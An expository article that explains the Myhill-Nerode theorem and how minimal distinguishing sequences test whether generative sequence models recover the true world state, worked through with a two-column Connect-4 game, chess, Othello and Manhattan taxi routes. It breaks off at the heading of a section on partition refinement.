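# Minimal distinguishing sequences as a behavioural test for world models, and the role of the Myhill-Nerode theorem

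## Histories, states and the question the test asks

In automata theory, a distinguishing sequence for two states of a machine is a sequence of inputs that the machine permits from one state and forbids from the other. The sequence is minimal when none of its shorter beginnings already separates the two states. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s guarantees that every pair of states in a finite machine has such a sequence, provided the machine has no redundant states. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this theory to build a test for neural networks that learn from sequences alone, such as the moves of a board game or the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides. They asked whether such a network learns anything that works like the board or the street map behind the sequences.

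The networks are generative sequence models, which work with sequences of tokens from a finite list. A token may be a move, a turn at a street corner, or a word. The tokens so far make up the history, which much of the literature calls the prefix, and the tokens that come after it form a suffix, or continuation. For each history, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. To generate a sequence, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the history and runs the model again. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the tokens that came next in the data. The data contain only moves or turns, so if the network learns to represent a board or a map, it does so as a by-product of predicting the next token.

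Whether a language model has acquired a world model depends on the definition, and researchers use the phrase in several ways. In work on planning, it often means an explicit component with a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for moving from state to state. Every language model trivially meets that definition. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes a construction in which the state is the entire token sequence and each new token leads to the sequence with that token appended. This gives as many states as there are histories. Two taxi routes that end at the same corner are different states and remain different whatever turns follow, so the construction lacks a basic feature of a map, which is that different routes can lead to the same place.

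Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, reserve the term "world model" for a representation of the world's state inside the network that a simple function can read off. They point out that a lookup table could give the right tic-tac-toe board for every sequence of moves, and they think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues instead define the term by behaviour. They count a model as having the world right when the continuations it allows depend only on the state that the history has reached, so a perfect lookup table would pass.

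"Allows" here means that the model gives each token of the continuation a probability above some small threshold. Differences in probability above that threshold do not matter. For example, a model that gives a left turn probability 0.7 after one route and 0.4 after another allows the turn in both cases.

### The world as a finite automaton

The experiments use games and street maps rather than ordinary prose because a tester must know the true state to check behaviour against it. "We needed test beds where we know what the world model is," Vafa said in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024).

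The formal description of such a world is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of tokens Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ. The automaton is deterministic because δ gives exactly one next state for each state and token.

Under the textbook definition, any set of states can be the accepting ones, so adding tokens to a rejected sequence can produce an accepted one. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 0s rejects "0" but accepts "00". Vafa and colleagues use simpler automata, in which every state accepts except a single reject state, and no token leads out of that state. A sequence is therefore legal only if all its prefixes are legal. This suits games and routes, where a later move cannot make an illegal one legal.

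The function δ handles one token at a time. Its extension to whole sequences, written δ* here, applies δ token by token:

- δ*(q, empty sequence) = q
- δ*(q, aw) = δ*(δ(q, a), w), where a is a single token and w is the rest of the sequence

A token a is legal in state q if δ(q, a) is not the reject state, and a suffix w is legal in q if δ*(q, w) is not the reject state. L(q) is the set of all non-empty suffixes legal in q. A history s reaches the state δ*(q₀, s), and many histories can reach the same state.

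Vafa and colleagues say that a model *recovers* the automaton if, for every accepting state q and every history that reaches q, the suffixes the model allows after that history are exactly those in L(q). Because L(q) depends only on the state, the model must allow the same set of suffixes after every history that reaches q, and that set must be the correct one.

The automaton is designed to specify only which moves are legal, not which ones a good chess player or a sensible driver would choose. For example, it is legal to throw away a queen, or to drive three sides of a block to get to the fourth.

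One can also describe the true world without mentioning states. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, represent chess by a function that returns the moves that may follow each sequence of moves. Such a function can also describe worlds too complicated for any finite automaton. However, it does not by itself identify which histories lead to the same state, and the test of Vafa and colleagues starts from that information.

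### Many histories, one state

Chess is an example of how many histories can lead to the same state. After one move by each side there are 400 possible games and 400 possible positions, one game for each. From the next half-move (a move by one player, also called a ply), different games can reach the same position. For example, White can bring out both knights in either order, with the same Black reply in between. In the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply* gives 8,902 games after three half-moves and 197,281 after four, while *Number of distinct chess positions after n plies* gives 5,362 and 72,078 positions. After eleven half-moves there are about 2.1 quadrillion games but only 726 billion positions, an average of nearly 2,900 histories per position.

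Under the *Laws of Chess* of FIDE, the international chess federation, two positions are the same only if the same pieces stand on the same squares, the same player has the move, and the possible moves of all the pieces agree. If a king that could still castle moves away and later returns, the board looks as it did before, but the right to castle is gone, so the position is different. Sameness therefore depends partly on what can come next, which is close to the idea that Myhill and Nerode made exact.

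Even this notion of position is too coarse for some purposes. Under the same laws, the game is drawn once each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. An automaton that enforces this rule has to include a move counter in its state, so identical boards with different counters are different states. The state needs to hold only the parts of the past that still affect which continuations are legal.

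Different routes on a street map can also lead to the same place. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with at most one street leaving an intersection in any compass direction. Each ride is a sequence that lists the origin and destination, then directions such as "east" and "north", and finishes with an end token. If the streets permit it, driving east and then north around a block leads to the same corner as driving north and then east.

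The state in this world is a pair made up of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The destination is included because the end token is legal only there, so two taxis at the same intersection with different destinations may end their rides at different places. The origin is the first token of every sequence, but it no longer matters once the taxi's current position is known. Counting all pairs, plus one state for a finished ride, gives 4,580² + 1 = 20,976,401 accepting states. Where drivers may make a turn only if they arrive from a particular street, Vafa and colleagues split the junction into two nodes in the graph, for much the same reason that a chess state must include whether the king has moved.

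### A game with two columns

Twenty million states are too many to work through by hand. Vafa and colleagues explain their ideas with a simpler world, cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid of seven columns. Play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. An even smaller version is enough for exact calculations.

An example game has two columns, each with room for three disks. Token 1 drops a disk into column 1 and token 2 drops one into column 2. A move is illegal if its column is full. Legality doesn't depend on whose disk it is, so the state is a pair (i, j), with i disks in column 1 and j in column 2. Play starts at (0, 0). Token 1 leads from (i, j) to (i+1, j) if i is less than 3, and to the reject state otherwise. Token 2 does the same for column 2. Since i and j each run from 0 to 3, there are 16 accepting states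 and one reject state.

The histories 12 and 21 both reach (1, 1). The history 11 reaches (2, 0). In general only the number of 1s and 2s matters, and their order does not, so (i+j)!/(i!·j!) histories reach the state (i, j):

| Disks in column 1 | 0 in column 2 | 1 in column 2 | 2 in column 2 | 3 in column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
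| 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

That makes 69 legal histories, counting the empty one, for 16 states. Twenty of the histories are complete games, and they all end on the same full board.

The extended transition function shows that the suffix 11 is legal in state (1, 1) but not in (2, 0). The history 12 leads to (1, 1), and the suffix then leads to (2, 1) and (3, 1), with every move legal. The history 11 leads to (2, 0), and the first move of the suffix leads to (3, 0). There is then no room for the last disk, so the automaton enters the reject state.

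The room left in each column determines which suffixes are legal. From (1, 1), a suffix may contain at most two 1s and at most two 2s, which leaves 18 non-empty possibilities. From (2, 0), it may contain at most one 1 and at most three 2s, which leaves 13. The sequences 12 and 21 both lead to (1, 1), so they have the same 18 legal suffixes. This makes them equivalent in the Myhill-Nerode sense, and each class of equivalent sequences is a state in the theorem's construction.

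### The next-token test and the state probe

Two checks on world models were already in use when Vafa and colleagues proposed theirs, and both grew up around board games.

The next-token test goes back to Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on up to 200,000 chess games in a notation that names the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. This notation lets a tester prompt the model in the middle of a move. If the prompt is the opening moves of a game followed by "f1", where a white bishop stands, the model's top-ranked next token is the square it predicts the bishop will move to. In one of their examples, the bishop can legally move to five squares. An answer of g2 would suggest that the model has lost track of the pawn there, and an answer of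 g1 would suggest that it has not tracked the piece on f1 as a bishop. They also used a stricter score, which in a position with five legal squares is the share of the model's top five predictions that are legal.

The usual form of the test is simpler. The tester gives the model a legal history and checks whether the token it ranks highest is legal, which requires the model's outputs and the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this at every step of games of the board game Othello, using a network whose 60 tokens stand for the 60 squares open to play. Vafa and colleagues did it for turns in Manhattan.

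The state probe uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes from a history on the way to a prediction. Li and colleagues collected the activations and the true board after each history, then trained a separate small classifier to predict from the activations whether a given square was black, white or empty. If the classifier does well on examples held back from its training, the activations carry information about the board. The probe requires much more access than the next-token test. The tester needs the activations, which the owner of a commercial model may not release, and a true state label for every history in the classifier's training set.

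The result also depends on the kind of classifier. Li and colleagues never got the error rate below 20 percent with a linear classifier, but got it as low as 1.7 percent with a small two-layer network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later argued that the same Othello network represents the board linearly.

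A good probe score does not show whether the network uses the information when it predicts. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output was a board with one square changed, and found that the predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. The result does not seem to hold for chess in general. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and found that in most of them the board state a probe extracts plays no causal role in next-token prediction.

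The test by Vafa and colleagues uses the probabilities a model gives to tokens after chosen histories and doesn't need the model's activations, so it applies to sequence models of any architecture. But the tester must be able to query the true automaton about any state and any suffix.

The test also differs from the older checks in comparing histories with each other. For a model trained on legal games of the two-column game, it checks whether the model allows the same suffixes after 12 as after 21, and different suffixes after 12 than after 11. Both comparisons are necessary. A model that gave each token probability one half after every history would correctly treat 12 and 21 alike, but would also treat 12 and 11 alike. A model that had memorised separate rules for each order of moves might distinguish 12 from 11 and still allow a suffix after 12 that it forbids after 21.

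## The Myhill-Nerode theorem and what it says about states

In the two-column game, the histories 12 and 21 have the same legal suffixes because both reach the state (1, 1). This explanation takes the states as given, but Myhill and Nerode constructed them from the set of legal sequences alone.

### Nerode equivalence

In automata theory, a language is any set L of finite sequences of tokens. For a game, L is the set of legal histories, including the empty one. Two histories s and t are Nerode-equivalent, written s ~ t, if the following holds for every suffix w:

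sw ∈ L if and only if tw ∈ L

Here sw means s followed by w, and w may be empty. A suffix w is a distinguishing suffix for s and t if exactly one of sw and tw is legal. The definition applies to illegal sequences as well as legal ones. A legal sequence is never equivalent to an illegal one, because the empty suffix distinguishes them.

The relation ~ is an equivalence relation, so it sorts all sequences into classes that do not overlap. By definition, s ~ s, and if s ~ t then t ~ s. If s ~ t and t ~ u, then for every w, sw is in L exactly when tw is, and tw is in L exactly when uw is, so s ~ u. The class of s, written [s], is the set of all sequences equivalent to s.

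Adding the same token to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent. Suppose s ~ t, and let a be any token. For every suffix w, aw is also a suffix, so saw is in L exactly when taw is. This means that sa ~ ta. Repeating the step shows that the histories stay equivalent however many tokens we add to both. Mathematicians call this property right invariance. The converse is false, because histories that are not equivalent can become equivalent. For example, 111 and 1112 are not equivalent in the two-column game, but adding a 1 makes both illegal, and all illegal sequences are equivalent.

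### Statement and proof

A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the sequences in it. The theorem covers every DFA that fits the textbook definition, and it has three parts:

1. A language is regular if and only if it has finitely many Nerode classes.
2. If the number of classes is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest DFA that accepts the language. This is the minimal DFA.
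3. The minimal DFA is unique, apart from the names of its states.

Trevisan and Williams (2012), in *Notes on State Minimization*, prove the first two parts with one short argument in each direction.

The first argument goes from the automaton to the classes. Take any DFA that accepts L, and suppose that the histories s and t both lead to the state q. Then for every suffix w:

δ*(q₀, sw) = δ*(q, w) = δ*(q₀, tw)

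The DFA ends in the same state either way, so it accepts both sequences or neither, and s ~ t. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so a DFA for L has at least as many states as L has classes. Since a DFA has finitely many states, every regular language has finitely many classes.

This gives a way to prove that an automaton cannot be any smaller. Trevisan and Williams use the language of strings of 0s and 1s with a 1 in the second-to-last place. The histories 00 and 01 are not equivalent, because adding a 0 gives 000, which is outside the language, and 010, which is inside it. Similar suffixes separate every other pair among 00, 01, 10 and 11, so any DFA for this language needs at least four states. Four states are also enough. Henzinger (2003), in *Myhill-Nerode Theorem*, lists exactly four classes for the language obtained by swapping 0s and 1s, which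 has a 0 in the second-to-last place.

The second argument goes from the classes to the automaton. Suppose L has finitely many classes, and build a DFA as follows:

- Its states are the classes.
- It starts in the class of the empty sequence.
- The state [s] is accepting if s is in L.
- From the state [s], the token a leads to the state [sa].

The last two rules use one member s to represent its whole class, so the construction is well defined only if every other member would give the same result. Suppose s ~ t. Taking the empty suffix shows that s is in L exactly when t is, so the third rule gives the same result for both. Right invariance gives sa ~ ta, so [sa] and [ta] are the same class, and the fourth rule also gives the same result.

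After reading a history s, the new automaton is in the state [s]. This is true at the start, and each token preserves it. The automaton accepts s exactly when s is in L, so L is regular. It has one state per class, and by the first argument, no automaton with fewer states accepts L, which proves the second part of the theorem.

For the third part, suppose L has k classes and some other DFA with k states accepts it. Histories from different classes lead to different states, and there are only as many states as classes, so each state corresponds to exactly one class. If we name each state after its class, the start state must be the class of the empty sequence, the accepting states must be the classes inside L, and the token a must lead from [s] to [sa], because the history sa leads to [sa]. The DFA is therefore the automaton constructed above with its states renamed.

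### Myhill's version and Nerode's

The theorem combines two results. In *Myhill, Church and Others*, Salomaa recalls that Myhill ran a seminar on automata at Berkeley in the spring of 1957 and later that year published notes on "the representation of events", where "event" is the older word for a language. Myhill's examples of finite automata included combination locks and cash registers. He required a machine's state to depend only on its previous state and the input just before it.

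Vafa and colleagues cite a 1957 technical report by Myhill, pages 112 to 137. It was probably the last part of a 137-page report to the US Air Force, since its page numbers fit the end of that report. A library catalogue lists the Air Force report under Bartky, Howard and Corbett (1957), *Fundamental Concepts in the Theory of Systems*. Nerode published his result in a four-page article, *Linear automaton transformations* (1958).

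*Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, a 1959 article by Rabin and Scott, contains both theorems. They printed Myhill's with his permission and simplified Nerode's, which used a more complicated kind of automaton. Nerode's relation counts x and y as equivalent if, for every string w, xw is in L exactly when yw is. Myhill's relation is stricter because it also allows any string z in front, so zxw must be in L exactly when zyw is, for every z and w.

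For a DFA with r states, Myhill's relation can produce up to rʳ classes, while Nerode's produces at most r. Rabin and Scott credit Nerode with observing that his relation gives the smallest automaton. In the two-column game, the order of the moves does not affect legality, so the two relations give the same classes. In general, Nerode's relation is the one suited to a test that fixes a history and varies only what follows it.

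### Seventeen classes in the two-column game

We can check the theorem by hand on the two-column game. Two histories with the same number of 1s and the same number of 2s reach the same state, so they are equivalent. If two legal histories differ in either count, then some column has room for r more disks after one history but not after the other. Dropping r disks into that column is therefore legal only after the first history, so the two histories are not equivalent. The 16 possible fillings of the board thus give 16 different classes.

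Any sequence with more than three 1s or more than three 2s is illegal, and no suffix can make it legal. These infinitely many sequences are all equivalent, so they form a seventeenth class, which corresponds to the reject state. The smallest DFA for the game therefore has 17 states, so the automaton with 16 accepting states and one reject state is minimal. The same reasoning gives 7⁷ + 1 = 823,544 classes for cumulative Connect-4 on a grid with seven columns and six rows.

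Only the empty suffix separates the full board, reached by 111222, from the reject state, reached by the illegal sequence 1111. No legal move follows either sequence, but 111222 is itself legal and 1111 is not. The set L(q) used by Vafa and colleagues leaves out the empty suffix, so it is empty for both states. This does not affect their test, which compares only accepting states. The empty suffix is accepted from every accepting state, so a non-empty suffix separates any two that differ.

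### A language with infinitely many classes

Some languages have no DFA. Suppose the tokens are an opening and a closing bracket, and a sequence is legal as long as it never closes a bracket that is not open. A suffix of five closing brackets is then legal after five opening brackets but illegal after four. In general, if n is greater than m, a suffix of n closing brackets separates a history of n opening brackets from a history of m. Each number of opening brackets therefore gives a different class, so there are infinitely many classes. By the theorem, no DFA can check this rule when brackets can be nested arbitrarily deep.

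Har-Peled (2020) calls such a collection of histories a fooling set, and notes that a language is non-regular exactly when it has an infinite one. The bracket language has one class for each number of brackets still open, and one more for illegal sequences. Building states from classes still works, but gives an automaton with infinitely many states, in effect a counter with no upper limit. If a rule forbids more than ten open brackets at once, the count runs from 0 to 10, and the language has 12 classes. Worlds without such a limit need a different version of the test.

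### The two halves that the test uses

The test of Vafa and colleagues depends on two consequences of the theorem:

- If two histories reach the same state, exactly the same suffixes are legal after both.
- If two histories reach different states of the minimal DFA, some suffix is legal after one and illegal after the other.

The first is true of every DFA that accepts the language, minimal or not, because the automaton is deterministic and keeps no record of how it reached a state. The second depends on minimality, and it can fail when a researcher chooses the states by looking at a board or a map.

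Suppose a researcher describes the two-column game by the full board, including the colours of the disks. Red moves first and the players alternate. After 12 there is a red disk in column 1 and a yellow one in column 2, while after 21 the colours are the other way round. The boards differ, but the same 18 non-empty suffixes are legal after both, so no suffix distinguishes them.

Counting every coloured board that can arise in play gives 58 instead of 16. Together with a reject state, these 58 boards form a DFA that accepts exactly the legal games. The full board appears in 14 colourings. Of the 1,653 pairs of different coloured boards, 176 (about 11 percent) have no distinguishing suffix. A model that failed to tell apart the boards in one of those pairs would make no mistake about legality.

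The same thing happens in Othello, a less artificial world, where Vafa and colleagues use the board as the state. For most of the game, the disks' colours affect which moves are legal, because a move has to trap some of the opponent's disks. But once the board is full, no move is legal whatever the colours are, so all full boards belong to one Nerode class.

A street map can also have redundant states. Suppose two intersections each have a single exit, and both exits go north to the same junction. Two taxis waiting at these intersections, with the same destination elsewhere, have exactly the same legal directions from then on. Their states are different on the map but count as one state under the theorem. The map's rules allow this layout because they limit each intersection to at most one street leaving in each direction, but don't limit how many streets arrive from the same side.

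Trevisan and Williams state that a DFA is minimal if each of its states can be reached by some history and every pair of states has a distinguishing suffix. If we pick one history for each state, these histories are all in different classes, so no DFA for the same language can have fewer states. A DFA that fails this test can be reduced by removing the states that no history reaches and merging those that no suffix distinguishes. In the coloured version of the game, merging brings the 58 boards back to 16.

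A description can also have too few states. For example, if a researcher leaves castling rights out of the description of a chess position, two histories with different legal moves can lead to the same description. The first consequence then fails, because the supposed state does not determine which suffixes are legal. A model that tracked castling rights correctly would appear to treat one situation as two. Merging states cannot fix this, because the description lacks information that the rules depend on.

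### States defined by behaviour

A Nerode class captures only what affects which later moves are legal. In the two-column game, this is the number of disks in each column. If the columns had no height limit, every sequence would be legal and the game would have a single class. A model could pass a test based on Nerode classes without recording the disks' colours. A researcher who cares about colours would have to use a different language, for example one in which the game stops when someone gets three in a row.

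The theorem also leaves open how a machine stores its states, because it concerns only which sequences the machine accepts. Two machines that accept the same language have the same Nerode classes, even if their internal workings are very different. An automaton has exact, explicit states, for example, while *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that language models may have comparable states in a continuous form, spread across the network and varying with context.

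The theorem also does not determine which of two states the distinguishing suffix will be legal from. From (1, 1) there is room for two disks in each column, and from (2, 1) there is room for one disk in column 1 and two in column 2. Every suffix that is legal from (2, 1) is also legal from (1, 1), so any suffix that distinguishes them must be legal from (1, 1) and illegal from (2, 1). The distinguishing suffixes are likewise all legal from the same state in 84 of the 120 pairs of different accepting states in the game. In the other 36 pairs, each state has a legal suffix that is illegal from the other.

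The theorem guarantees that a distinguishing suffix exists, but not that it is short. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) states the textbook result that "some finite string" distinguishes any two states of a minimal DFA. Finding that string takes an algorithm, which can also bound its length. When each column holds three disks, the empty board (0, 0) and the board (1, 0) allow the same suffixes of length one and two, and the shortest suffix that separates them is 111. If each column held 1,000 disks, the shortest would be 1,000 tokens long.

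## Why checking single next moves is not enough

Proposition 2.3 in the paper by Vafa and colleagues states that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every legal history, the model allows all the legal next tokens and no others. This seems to make it unnecessary to test suffixes of hundreds of tokens, which takes a lot of computation.

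One direction of the proof is immediate. A single token is a suffix of length one, so a model that allows the right suffixes after every history also allows the right next tokens.

For the other direction, take a legal history s and a suffix a₁a₂…aₖ. No token leads out of the reject state, so the suffix is legal exactly when each token aⱼ is legal after the history sa₁…aⱼ₋₁. The model allows the suffix exactly when it allows each aⱼ after that history. So if the model is right about single tokens after every legal history, it allows exactly the legal suffixes. Its behaviour after an illegal history doesn't matter, because the model and the automaton both reject the suffix at its first illegal token.

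A tester can carry out this check in full for the two-column game. Its 69 legal histories and two tokens give 138 yes-or-no questions, and a model that answers all of them correctly has recovered the game. A board with seven columns and six rows has 42!/(6!)⁷, or about 1.4 × 10³¹, complete games alone, so a tester has to sample histories and report how often the model is right. The proposition does not apply to models that are right almost always, such as the taxi models of Vafa and colleagues. Their scores on the next-token test round to 100 percent, but none is perfect.

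### One wrong answer out of 138

Suppose a model of the two-column game answers 137 of the 138 questions correctly, or 99.3 percent, and its one mistake is to forbid token 1 after the history 1. That mistake rules out every game that begins with 11, which removes 14 of the 68 non-empty legal histories and 4 of the 20 complete games. Forbidding token 1 on the empty board instead would rule out half of all games, while forbidding the last move of a game would rule out only that game. Single-token accuracy is the same in all three cases.

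The usual next-token test would miss this mistake because it checks only the token the model ranks highest. After the history 1, token 2 is legal and the model still allows it, so the model passes. The test can't detect a legal token that the model forbids, or an illegal token that the model allows but ranks below some legal token.

A perfect score on the next-token test can mean little. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on random walks along a line of five positions. The tokens are a step left, a step right and staying put, and the only illegal moves are steps off either end. All five networks scored 100 percent, but so would a model that ranked staying put first after every history, because staying put is always legal.

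The top-ranked token does measure a weaker property, which Balogh and Jelasity call soundness. A model is sound if the move it picks is legal after every legal history that has a legal continuation. They aim for soundness partly because a learner that sees only examples can't be expected to recover the language exactly. They cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no method can learn every regular language exactly from legal sequences alone. Soundness is enough for a program that only needs to avoid illegal moves, but it doesn't show that the model has the right states, since the model that always stays put is sound and keeps track of nothing.

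### Cumulative Connect-4

Vafa and colleagues' main example is cumulative Connect-4 with seven columns and n rows. They consider a model that gives each column probability 1/7 after every history. This model has no information about the board, but it allows an illegal move only when a column is full.

Each of the seven columns can hold from 0 to n disks, and n of those n + 1 possibilities leave room for another disk. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore (n/(n+1))⁷. For n = 1,000 this is about 99.3 percent, so a model that ignores the board and always allows every column is exactly right in nearly every state. But to generate a whole legal game, it would have to put exactly 1,000 disks in each column by chance, which has a probability of about 1 in 94 billion.

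The example depends on the height of the board. With the usual six rows, at least one column is full in 66 percent of states, and in those states a tester who compared the full set of moves the model allows with the legal ones would find the model wrong. Checking only the top-ranked token gives a higher score, about 86 percent, because all seven columns tie for first place and whichever one the tester picks has room in six sevenths of the states.

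The score also depends on which states the tester visits. In random play on the six-row board, the first column fills up after about 22 of the 42 moves on average. A tester who follows whole games would therefore make about half the checks in positions where no column is full and any answer is right.

One-move checks are weakest in worlds where the state rarely restricts the next move. In Othello, by contrast, a player can usually choose from only a few squares. Li and colleagues found that an untrained network's top choice was illegal 93.29 percent of the time. The error rate fell to 5.17 percent after training on championship games and to 0.01 percent after training on synthetic ones. In Manhattan, an untrained transformer scored 3 percent on the next-token test. A high score in either world is good evidence that the network has learned something about the rules.

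Memory alone is also not enough to get such a score. Li and colleagues retrained their network on a skewed set of 20 million games that contained none of the test sequences, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent. But a network can generalise well to new games and still retain less information about the board than the rules require.

### The interior of a pair of states

For two states q₁ and q₂, the Myhill-Nerode interior is the set of suffixes that are legal from both:

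interior(q₁, q₂) = L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂)

A suffix in the interior cannot distinguish the two states. For example, the two-column boards (1, 1) and (2, 0) have eight suffixes in their interior: 1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212 and 221. These include both single tokens, so the two boards have the same legal next moves. The shortest suffix that distinguishes them is 11.

In this game, 42 of the 120 pairs of different accepting states have the same legal next moves. Even a perfect model would allow the same next tokens in both states of such a pair, so comparing next tokens cannot show whether a model distinguishes the two states.

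In the seven-column game, the legal next moves depend only on which columns are full, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 different sets of legal moves. The six-row board has 823,543 accepting states. Two states picked at random have the same legal next moves about 14 percent of the time with six rows, and 98.6 percent of the time with 1,000 rows.

Interiors can also contain very long suffixes. Vafa and colleagues point out that on a board with n rows, if every column has fewer than k disks, any sequence of n − k moves is legal. So if two states of a 1,000-row board have every column less than half full, their interior contains every suffix of up to 500 tokens.

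They also show two boards with the same legal next moves, where the minimal distinguishing sequences are between 4 and 30 moves long. No suffix of one, two or three moves is legal from the first board and illegal from the second. The caption says the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ suffixes of length 29. This can't be a literal count, because seven tokens form only 7²⁹ sequences of that length, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴. The argument doesn't depend on this number, only on the lengths of the distinguishing sequences.

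There is some evidence that trained networks merge states with the same legal next moves. In the 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled histories, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They then scored how readily the resulting networks gave different predictions for histories that led to different states, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.625 when the two boards had different legal next moves, but only 0.458 when they had the same ones. All five kinds of network scored higher when the legal next moves differed, both in Othello and in the walk along a line. All five had scored at least 99.2 percent on the next-token test for Othello.

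They also trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board. We would expect this if the networks had kept only as much of the board as they needed for the next move.

The gap in scores could also arise because states with the same legal next moves tend to be similar in other ways. In the walk, for example, the three positions that allow every token are next to each other, so a network that confused neighbouring positions for reasons unrelated to their legal next moves would show a similar gap.

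### Asking at a different history

Even when a distinguishing suffix is long, the model's answer about its last token is a next-token prediction. For example, the suffix 11 separates the histories 12 and 11. The first 1 of the suffix is legal after both histories, but the second is legal after 121 and not after 111. Testing the suffix therefore ends in a one-move check at the histories 121 and 111, rather than at 12 and 11.

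In every minimal distinguishing sequence, all the tokens except the last form a suffix in the interior (an empty one if the sequence is a single token), so the two states first differ over the last token. One-move checks can find any error if the tester asks about the right token after the right history, which is consistent with Proposition 2.3. But the usual tests take their histories from ordinary games or rides, which may seldom reach the places where an error would show, and they look only at the top-ranked token.

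Toshniwal and colleagues' stricter chess score partly deals with the second problem, because it measures more than the top prediction, but it still uses positions from ordinary games.

Balogh and Jelasity measured how much the choice of histories matters in chess. In their experiment, the model plays Black and always makes its top-ranked move, while another program plays White and makes only legal moves. The strongest version of this program checks the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply to each legal White move, then plays the move for which that probability is highest. Each game starts from the opening of a game in the model's training data.

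One of their models learned from 10 million random games by ordinary next-token prediction. On games held back from training, 99.86 percent of its moves were legal. The share of experimental games that ended in an illegal move by the model depended heavily on how the program chose White's moves:

| How the program chose White's moves | Games ending in an illegal move by the model |
|---|---|
| The legal move the model itself ranked highest | 6.0% |
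| A random legal move | 9.3% |
| The legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 44.5% |

A single game gives the model many chances to make a mistake, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 99.86 percent. An error rate of 0.14 percent per move adds up to about a 7 percent chance of at least one error in 50 moves. The 6.0 percent in the first row is close to what we would expect from the held-out score, but the 44.5 percent is far above it. The program also counts a game as won if the model wrongly predicts that the game is over. With those cases included, the strongest version won 97.2 percent of games.

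A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, since the same program beat it in fewer than 40 percent of games that started from familiar openings. When the games started with 60 random half-moves instead, the program beat it in 86.4 percent of them. The model and the rules of chess were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the move histories.

### Longer suffixes in Manhattan

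Vafa and colleagues examined the effect of suffix length in the taxi data. They took pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after both. A model that treats every such pair alike scores 100 percent on this measure, called compression precision.

The model trained on random walks through Manhattan scored 100 percent on the check when the suffixes were a single token long, but 50 percent with the full boundary, which includes suffixes of any length. Anyone who compared only the next turns would have concluded that the model always recognises when two routes have led to the same situation.

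The score drops partly because longer continuations give a pair of routes more chances to fail. A pair fails if the model allows even one of the sampled continuations after the first route and forbids it after the second. If a model contradicted itself on 1 token in 1,000, independently each time, a comparison that covered 700 tokens would fail about half the time, while a comparison of single next turns would almost always succeed. The fall from 100 to 50 percent could therefore come from rare errors spread across the whole map or from serious errors about particular intersections.

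## How minimal distinguishing sequences are constructed

The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that every pair of states in a minimal DFA has a distinguishing suffix. If a tester knows the transition function δ, a simple algorithm finds a shortest one for every pair at once.

### Filling a table of pairs

The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each pair of different states, and it works in rounds:

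1. In round 0, mark every pair in which one state accepts and the other rejects. The empty suffix separates these pairs.
2. In each later round, look at every unmarked pair {p, q}. If some token a leads to a pair {δ(p, a), δ(q, a)} that already has a mark from an earlier round, mark {p, q} and record a.
3. Stop after a round that adds no marks.

The recorded tokens, read in order, give the suffix that separates a pair. In the two-column game, for example, the boards (1, 1) and (2, 0) are marked in round 2 with token 1. That token leads to (2, 1) and (3, 0), which were marked in round 1, also with token 1. The second 1 leads to (3, 1) and the reject state, which the empty suffix separates, so the suffix for the original pair is 11.

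The algorithm marks a pair in round h exactly when the pair's shortest distinguishing suffix has h tokens. If the shortest suffix that distinguishes p from q is aw, where a is its first token, then w distinguishes δ(p, a) from δ(q, a). No shorter suffix distinguishes these successors, because putting a in front of it would give a suffix shorter than aw that distinguishes p from q. So the algorithm marks the pair of successors exactly one round before it marks {p, q}.

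The two-column game has 17 states, counting the reject state, and so 136 pairs. Four rounds mark all of them:

| Round | Pairs marked | Groups of states still together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 78 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 17 |

The algorithm also finds redundant states, since a pair of states still unmarked at the end has no distinguishing suffix. In the version of the game with coloured disks, the unmarked pairs would be the 176 pairs of boards that differ only in colour.

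The table keeps only one suffix per pair, even when several are equally short. For example, the boards (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in both columns, so 111 and 222 both separate them. Which one the program records depends on the order in which it tries the tokens.

### Partition refinement

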